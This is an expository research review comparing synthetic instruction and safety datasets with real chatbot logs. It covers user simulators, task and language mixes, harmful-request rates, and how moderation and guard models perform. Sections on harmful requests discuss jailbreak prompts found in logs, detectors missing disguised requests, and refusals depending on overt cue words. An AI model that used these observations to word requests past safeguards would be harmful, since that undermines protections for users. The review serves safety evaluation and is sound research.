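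UserLM-8b predicted real user messages better than the assistant version of Llama-3-8B told to act as a user, both for held-out WildChat users and on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 4.3 on WildChat and 7.4 on PRISM, compared with 21.4 and 36.3 for the assistant model. In PRISM, the gap was largest for the first message, which is the one most like an entry in a synthetic instruction set.

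The table compares other aspects of the users' behaviour. A dash means that there is no human figure.

| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o told to act as a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct words between first messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Word overlap with the stated goal | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | – | 63.5 | 1.4 |
| Staying in the user's role | – | 94.0% | 38.9% |

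The first row compares pairs of opening messages, and a higher figure means they share fewer words. GPT-4o's openings were much more alike than real users'. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation. The F1 score for ending conversations is high only if a simulator stops at most of the points where real users stopped and seldom stops elsewhere.

The last row comes from a test in which the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. As the simulated user, GPT-4o answered its own question in about 61% of cases, reverting to an assistant's behavior.

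None of these rows directly measures how much information a message leaves out. Low word overlap with the goal shows that a simulator isn't copying the goal's wording, but a message can use entirely new words and still include every detail.

Naous and colleagues got better evidence on this point by running ten conversations on each of 65 maths and coding tasks from Laban and colleagues' collection, with GPT-4o as the assistant. GPT-4o solved 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did.

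| Task | User | Task details revealed | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-4o | 97.1% | 85% |
| Maths | UserLM-8b | 76.5% | 46% |
| Coding | GPT-4o | 79.1% | 70% |
| Coding | UserLM-8b | 76.6% | 63% |

Maths accounts for roughly 70% of the fall, although the overall averages imply that only about a third of the tasks were maths. UserLM left out almost a quarter of the details in the maths problems, and an assistant needs every one of them to solve a problem reliably. The results were much closer in coding, where the two simulators revealed about the same amount. Most of the fall therefore probably comes from details that UserLM never supplied, and a smaller part from its wording and pace.

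The researchers' settings may have increased the omissions. They discarded any UserLM message over 25 words, because long messages tended to reveal the whole problem, and they prevented UserLM from ending the conversation. A real user could write a longer message or notice that a number was missing. The 57.4% is good evidence that GPT-4o struggles with incomplete requests, but not an estimate of how often real users would succeed.

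### Why a better assistant can be a worse simulator

One likely reason is the assistant bias that Jeong and colleagues investigated. A model trained to be thorough and cooperative poorly imitates users who type as little as they can and keep to their own aims. In one test, the assistant did not answer the simulated user's question and suggested another topic. UserLM-8b stuck to its original question in about 95% of cases, and GPT-4o in 71%.

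The effects of assistant training can persist even after a model learns from real users. Naous and colleagues trained one version of UserLM-8b from the base Llama-3-8B model and another from the version already trained as an assistant. On average, a detector of AI-written text gave the first version's messages an 80% likelihood of being human-written and the second version's 57%. Real users' messages scored 90%.

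The evidence that better assistants are worse user simulators is weaker. The prompted Llama-3-8B assistant predicted users less well than a smaller 1B assistant, and GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o mini on only two of six measures, but these are few comparisons. Among the 31 simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, more capable GPT models tended to be better simulators, while other families showed no reliable trend. It is safer to conclude that skill as an assistant does not reliably carry over to simulating users.

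### People and simulators as customers

Zhou and colleagues' customer-service study shows how simulators can make an agent look better than it is. Human participants and simulators received the same written instructions, including the customer's goal, and dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers compared the two groups' behaviour on four dimensions, using the 0-to-100 similarity score they used for communication style. The last column gives the range across the simulators in the main results.

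| Dimension | What it includes | One group of people against another | Simulators against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 22.1 to 60.8 |
| Information pattern | How much users reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 19.5 to 88.9 |
| Clarification | Questions, uncertainty, pushback | 88.0 | 38.5 to 83.1 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations, changes of approach | 93.5 | 50.7 to 88.1 |

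One task involved returning an air purifier. The human customer gave a name and postcode without writing a full sentence, answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, explained that it did not remember the order number, confirmed the refund method, and finished in three turns.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators that volunteer information, stay cooperative after mistakes and never become frustrated. They did not vary these habits one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from volunteering information. Even the best simulators differed from people most in communication style, so other habits may matter as much.

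The human figure may itself be too high. The participants were playing customers and had the customer's details in front of them, whereas real customers may not have their order number or know exactly what they want.

All four trained user models, including UserLM, produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following complicated instructions, and UserLM's behaviour supports that explanation. It included 4.8 identifiers per turn, such as order numbers and email addresses, compared with 2.6 for people, and sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the agent. UserLM left out necessary numbers in maths but gave too many details here, so a low success rate isn't enough to show that a simulator is realistic.

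Asking a simulator to hold back information had mixed results. In a test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually and express uncertainty, among other things. The share of its words that came in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, closer to the human 32%. But it expressed uncertainty in 13% of turns, up from 7%, while people did so in 6%.

### Whether synthetic instructions are too complete

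Methods such as Self-Instruct and Magpie involve no user's goal that a message could reveal or hold back. If a model writes "What is the weather?" under one of these methods, there is no intended city missing from the question. So even if simulated users reveal too much, it doesn't follow that synthetic instructions do too.

An auditor can still use Herlihy and colleagues' severity labels to judge whether a good answer depends on facts that the message lacks. The labels work equally well on real and synthetic messages. No published comparison appears to apply such labels to both a large synthetic instruction set and a chat log, so the evidence on single-message sets is indirect.

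Some evidence suggests that models write overly complete messages. In Naous and colleagues' test, assistants were especially bad at predicting users' first messages. Jeong and colleagues' reconstructed WildChat messages also left less for later turns than the real ones did. But in both studies, the model was imitating a particular user with a known goal or conversation.

How much synthetic instructions leave unsaid probably depends a lot on how developers generate them. Evol-Instruct and FineInstructions both tend to produce fuller requests, while Self-Instruct's short instructions could easily omit as much as real messages do.

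Models can also leave information out when told exactly what to remove. Wen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini write 486 vaguer variants of the researchers' final queries. They paired each variant with the researcher's first query and asked GPT-4o which one a model had written. GPT-4o was right in 58% of cases in one run and 54% in another, close to guessing. However, an untrained judge is a weak test, and each variant started from a human query. The result shows that a model can write a believable incomplete query, but not that a generator will produce such queries as often as people do.

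A direct comparison would be fairly simple:

1. Draw random opening messages from the synthetic set and from two chat logs, after removing templates.
2. Hide the source and have the same judge label each message as having a critical gap, a minor gap or enough information. The judge should also name what is missing.
3. Have people check a sample. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, two models deciding whether a WildChat user's request was ambiguous reached an agreement of only 0.52.
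4. Compare the rates and the kinds of gap, using the difference between the two logs as a baseline.
5. For the logs, check whether the missing detail appears in a later message. This separates users who supply information gradually from those who never supply it.

With 600 messages from each source and rates near 23%, chance alone would usually produce a difference of less than about five percentage points.

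## Comparing tasks, topics and languages

Synthetic instructions can match real users' wording, and leave out as much detail as real users do, but still contain the wrong mix of requests. An auditor can check this by comparing how common each kind of request is in the two sets. Published figures for real use vary widely, so the auditor first has to know what each figure measures.

### What people ask for

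In a sample of 1,000 English WildChat conversations, Zhao and colleagues found that 61.9% opened with a request for creative or assisted writing and only 6.7% with one for coding. *AI Fiction in the Wild* covers more than 500,000 English WildChat conversations, over a third of which involve stories, role-play, fan fiction or erotica. Heavy users produce a disproportionate amount of this fiction (one returned to the same time-travel story in more than 30 conversations), so these shares do not show how many people want help with writing.

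OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish summaries of their own logs. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, three-quarters of conversations concern practical guidance, information or writing, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* gives the share of each. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations on its chat site, Claude.ai, by the occupation whose work they resembled. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* sorted them by what Claude produced, and added conversations from Cowork, a product for longer tasks. Microsoft's *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations but published only rankings.

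| Product | Period | Unit | Most common uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to April 2024 | English conversations, by first message | Creative or assisted writing 61.9%, analysis and explanation 13.6%, coding 6.7%, factual questions 6.3%, maths 6.1% |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Mid-2025 | Messages | Practical guidance 29%, writing 24%, seeking information 24% |
| Copilot, personal accounts | January to September 2025 | Conversations, by topic | First technology, then work and career, then health and fitness |
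| Claude.ai | February 2026 | Conversations, by occupation | Computing and mathematical work 35% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Spring 2026 | Conversations, by output | Explanations 17%, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11% |

The three leading uses of ChatGPT were the same in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The fastest-growing use was making, analysing or finding images and other media, which reached 7.8% of messages.

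### Why the figures disagree

Requests differ by product and by device. Health and fitness was Copilot's most common topic on phones at every hour, while work and career led on desktop computers from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. Companies also leave some traffic out of the usage data they publish. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that the data probably understates business and technical use.

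The mix of uses also changes quickly. Over about a year, the share of ChatGPT messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. On Claude.ai, coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use of Claude also rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

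Counting messages instead of conversations gives more weight to tasks that need a lot of back-and-forth. In Claude chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds. If such conversations made up 10% of a log and all the others had three rounds, blog posts and articles would account for about a third of user messages. Counting calls to a model also distorts the mix of tasks, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits one job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each as a separate task.

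The choice of categories can change the result even within one company's data. Computing and mathematical work made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations in February, but code and other technical products were only about a sixth of what Claude produced in the spring. Some of that difference may come from programmers moving to Claude Code. But the two schemes would also classify the same conversation differently. If someone asks why a program crashes, the first would count it as computing work and the second as an explanation. Rankings also depend on how finely topics are divided. Copilot's list separates programming from technology but groups fitness with medical concerns, and splitting health further would have lowered health's rank.

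For these reasons, a developer comparing a synthetic set with real use has to run the same classifier on both, with the same categories and unit of analysis. The companies' figures are better suited to catching large errors, such as a set for a general chatbot that contains hardly any requests for advice.

### What synthetic sets contain

No published audit appears to compare the tasks in a widely used synthetic set with those in a chat log under one scheme. The comparison of 15 datasets by Zhu and colleagues, for example, does not cover tasks. *Instruction Pre-Training* (2024) sampled 500 texts to which a model had added instructions and responses, and used GPT-4 to assign each pair to a task category from a fixed list. The pairs covered 49 categories, which the paper takes as a sign of diversity. But a set can cover every category and still have very different proportions of tasks from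 those in real requests.

How developers build a set gives some indication of its mix. Patel and colleagues report that 10.6 million of the queries behind FineInstructions came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, and 7.47 million from Reddit. WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and the Arena together supplied about 1.24 million, or 5.5% of the total. The starting material is mostly questions people asked other people, though the final mix also depends on which documents match which templates.

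Chatbot users often want help with a text they already have. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that two-thirds of writing messages involve changing user-supplied text, for example by editing, translating or summarising it. Writing accounts for 24% of messages, so these requests make up about 16% of all use. Few people post a draft email on a forum for strangers to polish. A generator also has no draft and must invent one. Alpaca's instructions average only 20 tokens, which leaves little room for a text to edit.

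Synthetic sets therefore probably contain too few editing requests and too many self-contained questions. Those built from documents are also likely to lack requests for advice about a user's own circumstances. Text-only sets have no equivalent of the 7.8% of ChatGPT messages that involve media.

Maths and coding are harder to judge. Developers have reason to generate many such tasks because a program can check the answers. A set with 20% coding would have three times WildChat's share, but it could still have too little for Claude.ai. Developers may also include extra maths to build a skill, so a surplus is not always a mistake.

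### A university chatbot as a controlled case

Kucia and Gawlik made, on a small scale, the kind of direct comparison that is missing for the large sets. Class schedules were the topic of 8.3% of their 1,851 generated questions, compared with 27.0% of the 322 questions from students. Internships were more common in the generated questions (9.7%) than in the students' (2.2%).

| Measure | Generated | Students |
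|---|---|---|
| Share of the three largest categories | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Web pages or documents that the questions draw on | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the most-used source | 5.5% | 25.3% |
| Share of the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions that no single source can answer | 0% | 49% |

The figures for sources leave out the 157 student questions in the last row, which needed live data or personal details or were too ambiguous to match with a page. A generator that works from documents will rarely produce such questions, so a test built from its output cannot show whether the chatbot asks for clarification or declines to answer when it should.

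The difference in size between the two sets does not explain the gap in categories. In the earlier check with random samples, a sample of 165 generated questions, matching the number of student questions with a source, already covered 93% of the categories in the full generated set. Generating more questions mostly added new documents and hardly any new needs.

The counts of 165 and 53 sources are less comparable, because a larger set of questions covers more pages. Even if the generated questions were spread evenly across the sources, a sample of 165 of them would cover only about 105 of the 165 sources. The shares of the most-used sources are better evidence that students' needs are concentrated.

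This concentration affected the chatbot's test results. Kucia and Gawlik tried three search set-ups and checked how often the right source appeared among the first five results. The set-ups succeeded on 82% to 90% of the generated questions but only 53% to 55% of the students'. Returning the same five most requested sources for every question would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, as high as the best set-up. The set-up that did best on the generated questions, which combined two search methods, had no advantage on the students' questions and took eight times as long as the fastest one.

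The students' questions came from a survey of only 89 people. The gap for class schedules is too large to be sampling error, but some smaller categories contain very few questions, such as thesis procedures, whose 1.2% share represents four. The study also used the generator's default settings, and a developer who specified the mix of topics could get a different result.

### Why generators spread their questions

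Suppose a developer has *N* documents and asks a model for the same number of questions about each. If $N_c$ of the documents concern topic *c*, the topic's share of the synthetic set is

$$Q(c) = \frac{N_c}{N}$$

A topic's share of synthetic instructions depends on how much has been written about it, whereas its share of real users' questions depends on how often people need it. For example, a timetable that every student consults may take up one page, while internship rules that few students read fill several documents.

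An outline of topics, like a collection of documents, determines how often each topic comes up. UltraChat has 30 topics, each with 30 to 50 equally sized subtopics, so before filtering, every topic had to make up between 2.0% and 5.4% of the factual questions, however popular or obscure it was. Filters that remove near-duplicates, like the one in Self-Instruct, flatten the distribution further.

Researchers at Apple found a related pattern in music requests. In *Synthetic Query Generation using Large Language Models for Virtual Assistants*, Sannigrahi, Fraga-Silva and colleagues (2024) had language models write 40 requests for each of 14,161 artists, based on the introduction to the artist's Wikipedia article. They then used a simple language model built from two years of real voice assistant requests to estimate how likely each request was. An artist's name alone came closest to real use,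 followed by templates such as "play music by" plus a name. The generated requests often mentioned a particular song or album from the article, and they resembled rare real requests.

The comparison favours the templates because experts had based them on frequent real requests. The score also adds up over the words of a request, so longer requests tend to look less likely, and the models' requests averaged about eight words while the templates averaged about four. Summing the score this way is reasonable for estimating how often people make a particular request, but it doesn't separate the effect of unusual subject matter from that of extra words.

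### Languages

Alpaca is entirely in English. Zhao and colleagues measured the languages of four human datasets by turn:

| Dataset | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 14.7% |
| Open Assistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
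| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% |

Alpaca is English-only, so the total variation between it and WildChat is 0.47, the share of WildChat that is not in English. That is almost twice the total variation between two real logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, which is 0.25 over the groups in the table. But the total variation between Alpaca and ShareGPT is only 0.08, so an auditor who used ShareGPT alone would see little wrong with an English-only set.

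WildChat is a poor guide to which languages other than English people use. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users mainly write in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. WildChat's figures count turns rather than users, but the order of the languages is still very different. About a quarter of WildChat's users were in Russia or China. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in either country, which may be why so many people there used a free site.

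Tasks may also differ by language. The 61.9% share for writing covers only English conversations, so it doesn't measure what WildChat's Chinese or Russian speakers wanted.

### From chat to long tasks

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M recorded people typing into a plain chat page. Since then, a growing share of use has moved to agents, which work through long tasks with files and other tools. Anthropic compared the two for blog posts and articles, where people make similar requests in both. The median conversation in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds, whereas the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. The person hands over the whole job at the start, so old chat logs are a poor model of how people now ask for the same task.

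The change has gone furthest inside AI companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. Few other workplaces are likely to be near that ratio yet.

Developers already generate tool-use conversations with simulated users, as in *Olmo 3*, but outsiders have little data on real use to compare them with. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, although it publishes only aggregate results. An audit based on the older chat logs can check a synthetic set's questions and writing tasks, but it will miss most of the work people now give to agents.

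## Comparing harmful and sensitive requests

A synthetic set can match a chat log in tasks and languages and still contain almost none of the log's harmful requests. A dataset's harm profile is the frequency, type and wording of its harmful or sensitive requests. Frequency is the easiest of these to measure, but the result depends heavily on which log and detector are used.

### How often users send harmful requests

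OpenAI's Moderation tool is an automatic classifier for sexual, violent, hateful and similar content. Zhao and colleagues ran it on six datasets, and Yan and colleagues later ran it on ShareChat.

| Dataset | Who wrote the messages | User turns flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Experts | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A model | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who posted conversations | 0.16% |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | 0.53% |
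| ShareChat | Users who shared a link | 2.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | People trying out models | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of free chatbots | 6.05% |

The tool flagged about five of Alpaca's 52,002 instructions and about 160,000 messages in WildChat. People wrote Dolly's instructions, yet its rate is even lower than Alpaca's. A rate near zero is therefore typical of instructions written to train a helpful assistant, whether people or a model wrote them. The LMSYS figure comes from a sample of 1,000 examples, so it could be off by about a percentage point.

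Sexual content accounts for 88.5% of WildChat's flagged user turns. The tool flagged about 0.7% of all turns for other reasons alone, which is still about 70 times Alpaca's total flagged rate. A single rate for WildChat would mostly measure how much sexual material people request on a free site.

Free, anonymous access probably raises the rate, as Ai2 warns. Copied jailbreak prompts contribute relatively little. Zhao and colleagues tracked seven, several of them for erotica, and 211 users sent one of them, "Narotica", 3,903 times. Even if the tool flagged every copy of all seven, they would make up only about 6% of WildChat's flagged turns.

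Voluntary sharing can push the rate in either direction. The rate is 0.16% in ShareGPT and 2.9% in ShareChat, although users chose to publish the conversations in both. Changes in the Moderation tool or earlier cleaning of the ShareGPT files may explain part of that gap. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied screenshots of companion chatbots that users had posted on Reddit and found strongly flagged content in 26.8% of the dialogues, counting both the user's and the chatbot's messages. They acknowledge that people tend to post extreme exchanges, and Reddit users often treated the harmful ones as entertainment.

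Detectors also disagree about the same messages. On WildChat's user turns, Detoxify, an open-source classifier, flagged 8.12% and Moderation 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were indeed toxic, so each tool misses a lot. If the two tools missed messages independently and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be

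$$\frac{8.12\% \times 6.05\%}{3.73\%} \approx 13\%$$

False alarms would make this estimate too high, and blind spots that the tools share would make it too low.

*sharetrawl* reports results from several detectors run on its log. Detoxify flagged 1.69% of turns and Llama Guard 3 1B flagged 4.80%. *sharetrawl* uses a Detoxify threshold of 0.5 for toxicity, while Zhao and colleagues used 0.1. Comparing the two sets therefore requires the same threshold as well as the same detector.

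The most common type of harm also depends on the source. In *sharetrawl*, a model judged whole conversations, including the assistant's responses, and flagged 6.15%. It labelled 84% of those as misinformation and only 13% as sexual. Moderation has no misinformation category, so it could not have found any in WildChat. In OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), more than half of the safety prompts concern illicit activity. A developer who copies the mix of harms from one source will leave out any harm that source has no category for.

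### Distress in ChatGPT conversations

Some sensitive messages are not toxic at all. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress or unhealthy attachment:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
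| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the first row, the user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Yan and colleagues cite more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by mid-2025, so 0.15% of them is over a million people a week.

Signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. At that rate, a dataset the size of Alpaca would contain about 26 such messages. Moderation flagged about five Alpaca instructions for any reason. The two figures come from different detectors, so an auditor would have to read the instructions to confirm that such messages are scarcer in Alpaca.

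OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. Suppose a detector catches 99% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of all others. If 0.01% of messages contain such signs, there are 100 real cases in a million messages. The detector finds 99 of them but also flags about 10,000 other messages, so an auditor who counted flags would overestimate the rate about a hundredfold.

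Developers' lists of harms can also lag behind what users bring up, and safety prompts generated from such a list will have the same gaps. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests only in October 2025. In difficult test conversations, the previous GPT-5 model met OpenAI's standards 77% of the time for suicide and self-harm, 50% for emotional reliance and 27% for other mental health emergencies. The three tests may not be equally hard, but the results suggest that models handle established categories best.

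### Detectors and the wording of real requests

Early evidence that harmful requests to chatbots have their own style comes from *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023). It uses 10,166 opening queries that people sent to the public demo of the Vicuna chatbot over two weeks in spring 2023. With help from automatic filters, four researchers labelled 7.10% of the queries as toxic and 1.75% as jailbreak attempts.

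Lin and colleagues then tested two commercial moderation tools and two toxicity models. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are toxic, recall is the share of toxic messages that the detector flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% |
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6% |
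| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6% |

OpenAI's tool missed about 88% of the toxic queries. By these figures, it would have flagged only about 1% of all queries, while people judged 7.1% to be toxic. The rates Zhao and colleagues measured may therefore be far too low, although OpenAI has updated its tool over the years.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between social media and chat. People post insults and opinions on social media, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and a toxic request can look friendly. To test this, they trained the same small model on different data. Its F1 was 42.7% with six older toxicity datasets combined and 72.1% with half of ToxicChat. Its recall on jailbreaks rose from 5.1% to 83.5%.

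Guard models, which check messages for an assistant, have improved since then, but ToxicChat is still difficult for them. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared 15 guard models, including their own. F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.61 on ToxicChat and from 0.71 to 0.87 on the prompts of Aegis-2.0, a dataset made for training and testing guard models. Llama Guard 3 1B, which flagged the most turns in *sharetrawl*, had the lowest ToxicChat score.

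Shieldstral did best on ToxicChat, where Oblakov and colleagues measured its score at 0.61. Its developers' paper, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), reports an average F1 of 0.849 across text benchmarks. A developer who saw only that average might expect far better results on real queries.

Part of the gap between the two datasets may come from how rare toxic queries are in ToxicChat. A detector that catches 85% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.89 when half the prompts are harmful, but 0.68 when 7.1% are.

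Definitions also differ. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes an audit of ToxicChat's labels in which many apparent errors came from differences in what was being judged. ToxicChat labels offensive language and jailbreak attempts, while some safety systems judge whether the exchange enables harm. A jailbreak attempt that the chatbot refuses can therefore count as toxic under ToxicChat's scheme and safe under the other. The later scores are good evidence that detectors trained on curated prompts transfer imperfectly to real ones, but they are not good evidence that today's guards miss half of all dangerous requests.

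### Stock phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench

Many researchers test refusals with two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. According to *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), an uncensored chat model, Wizard-Vicuna-30B, wrote AdvBench's 520 prompts, so AdvBench is itself synthetic. People wrote HarmBench's requests. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), HarmBench's creators had GPT-4 condense AI companies' usage policies into guidelines and then devised requests that break laws or norms.

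Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, listed the most frequent words and phrases in both sets. The lists were dominated by openly incriminating language, such as "steal confidential information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". Phrases such as "step-by-step instructions" were also common. They argue that such words are rarely necessary in a request and seem chosen to trigger a model's safeguards.

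They also compared every pair of prompts within each set. In AdvBench, over 45% of the prompts were near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts had no close match, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample of school maths problems. HarmBench was much more varied, and 84% of its prompts had no close match at that threshold.

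*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* reports less duplication than Golchin and Wetter. Removing near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.85 from a pool of three benchmarks left 360 of AdvBench's 520 prompts and all 200 selected HarmBench requests. The counts differ partly because removing duplicates keeps some prompts from each similar group, while Golchin and Wetter counted only prompts without a close match as unique. Similarity scores also depend on the model that produces them. In both studies, though, the machine-written set is far more repetitive than the human-written one.

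Harmful prompts can also be too uniform in length. HarmBench's requests run from 6 to 39 tokens, with a mean of 18. WildJailbreak is a synthetic set that developers also use as training data, and a sample of its disguised harmful requests averages 142 tokens. WildChat messages vary far more in length than either set, although the WildChat messages in this comparison include harmless ones.

The wording has practical consequences, because Golchin and Wetter found that refusals depended heavily on these overt cues.

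### Whether real offenders avoid incriminating words

Golchin and Wetter base their criticism on the premise that even unskilled offenders rarely write so openly. They take this premise from research into security attacks, which describes attackers as hiding their intent, crafting their requests carefully and writing unlike ordinary users. In their measurements, they compare the benchmarks with maths problems, not with harmful requests from a chat log.

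Evidence from logs contradicts the premise as a general rule:

- Jailbreaks made up only about a quarter of ToxicChat's toxic queries. The rest involved no trick that the researchers recognised.
- Students in the school logs described below asked chatbots directly about building a bomb and stabbing other students.
- Users of companion chatbots, in Chu and colleagues' screenshots, were terse and often crude, and they usually introduced the harmful content themselves.

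These cases are limited evidence about offenders. ToxicChat's label covers offensive and sexual content that may involve no crime, the students may have been joking or testing the chatbot, and much of the companion chat is role-play. Careful offenders are also likely to avoid a site if they are told it will publish their messages, so public logs overrepresent careless users.

Blunt requests can also differ in wording from AdvBench's. A student who wants to know how to do something dangerous usually asks directly, while AdvBench prompts use stock phrases about tutorials, detailed guides and getting caught. This difference is consistent with the low recall of the 2023 detectors, since many toxic queries apparently lacked the words those detectors looked for.

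The premise is therefore more plausible for skilled attackers than for users in general. A realistic harm profile needs both disguised and blunt requests, and the blunt ones should be worded as real users word them. An auditor could test the premise directly by counting how often the benchmarks' stock phrases appear in the harmful messages in WildChat's restricted version, which none of these studies did.

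### Requests whose harm depends on the person

Many messages are not clearly harmful or harmless. For *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of motives for the same question. In one example, someone asks for classic jokes that have stood the test of time. The person may be collecting them for a coffee-table book or looking for material to adapt into something offensive. No classifier could distinguish these motives from the message alone.

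Zheng and colleagues built the set by having GPT-4o write questions and motives, then keeping the 45 questions for which at least five of six human annotators agreed with the intended motive. The questions show that one wording can serve both purposes, but because a model wrote them, they don't show how often real users send such requests.

Synthetic safety data tends to lack this middle ground because developers usually start with a category of harm and ask for text that belongs to it, so the text has to reveal the harm. For part of Shieldstral's training data, Calvi and colleagues produced about 4.4 million samples by having a model rewrite harmless text to fit a chosen category of harm. In one example, a message encourages someone to set a place on fire while the occupants sleep.

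Filtering removes more of the ambiguous cases. HarmBench excludes requests with plausible benign uses. Calvi and colleagues removed samples from public datasets when a model disagreed with the existing label. This corrects mistakes but probably also discards cases on which reasonable judges differ. These choices make a classifier easier to train and test but leave fewer requests that require judgement.

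The right label can also depend on the service. Calvi and colleagues point out that content suited to a cybersecurity tool may be harmful on a mental health platform, yet most guard models label it the same way in both places. An auditor can record these differences by labeling each request as benign, dual-use or malicious and noting the assumed setting. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* also treats dual-use and malicious prompts separately.

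### Distress without a named danger

People in distress may never mention suicide, self-harm or any other word on a list of harms. One of OpenAI's examples is a user who is frightened of aircraft overhead and believes someone is stealing their thoughts. In another, a user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people. Neither message asks for anything dangerous, and the second is worrying only if the person is withdrawing from others.

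A generator told to write a self-harm request will probably name self-harm, for the same reason that it makes a crime explicit. Datasets of single messages also cannot show emotional reliance that develops over weeks. Yet in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations, among other situations.

To compare distress in a synthetic set and a log of real user messages, an auditor has to read messages that no toxicity detector flagged. A practical method is to draw a random sample from each, add messages about relationships, sleep, money and loneliness, and have clinicians label them all without knowing which set each came from. The auditor can estimate the rate of distress only from the random samples, because the added messages come from topics chosen to contain more of it.

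### Children's requests

Children's harmful requests to chatbots differ from adults'. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) examined two school logs: 282 prompts from a science class and 26,525 prompts from a chatbot that several teachers used.

Some students asked about sex, insulted the chatbot or asked how to pick a teacher's pocket. Several asked for a legal way to do something illegal, which suggests they knew it was wrong. One asked, "My mum says I'm a mistake, am I?" Khoo and colleagues include this message among the unsafe prompts, although it contains no explicit mention of danger, because self-harm detection has to account for what children face.

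A child may also ask something dangerous out of ignorance. Khoo and colleagues' test prompts include "Can I microwave my phone to recharge it?" The message is harmful only because of what the child might do next, and there is no malicious intent to detect. The researchers wrote such questions because children are more likely to ask what a vulgar word means than to request explicit material.

One of the two teachers interviewed said that students typed inappropriate queries far more often when working alone than in groups. A log of supervised lessons would therefore understate how often the same children type such queries at home.

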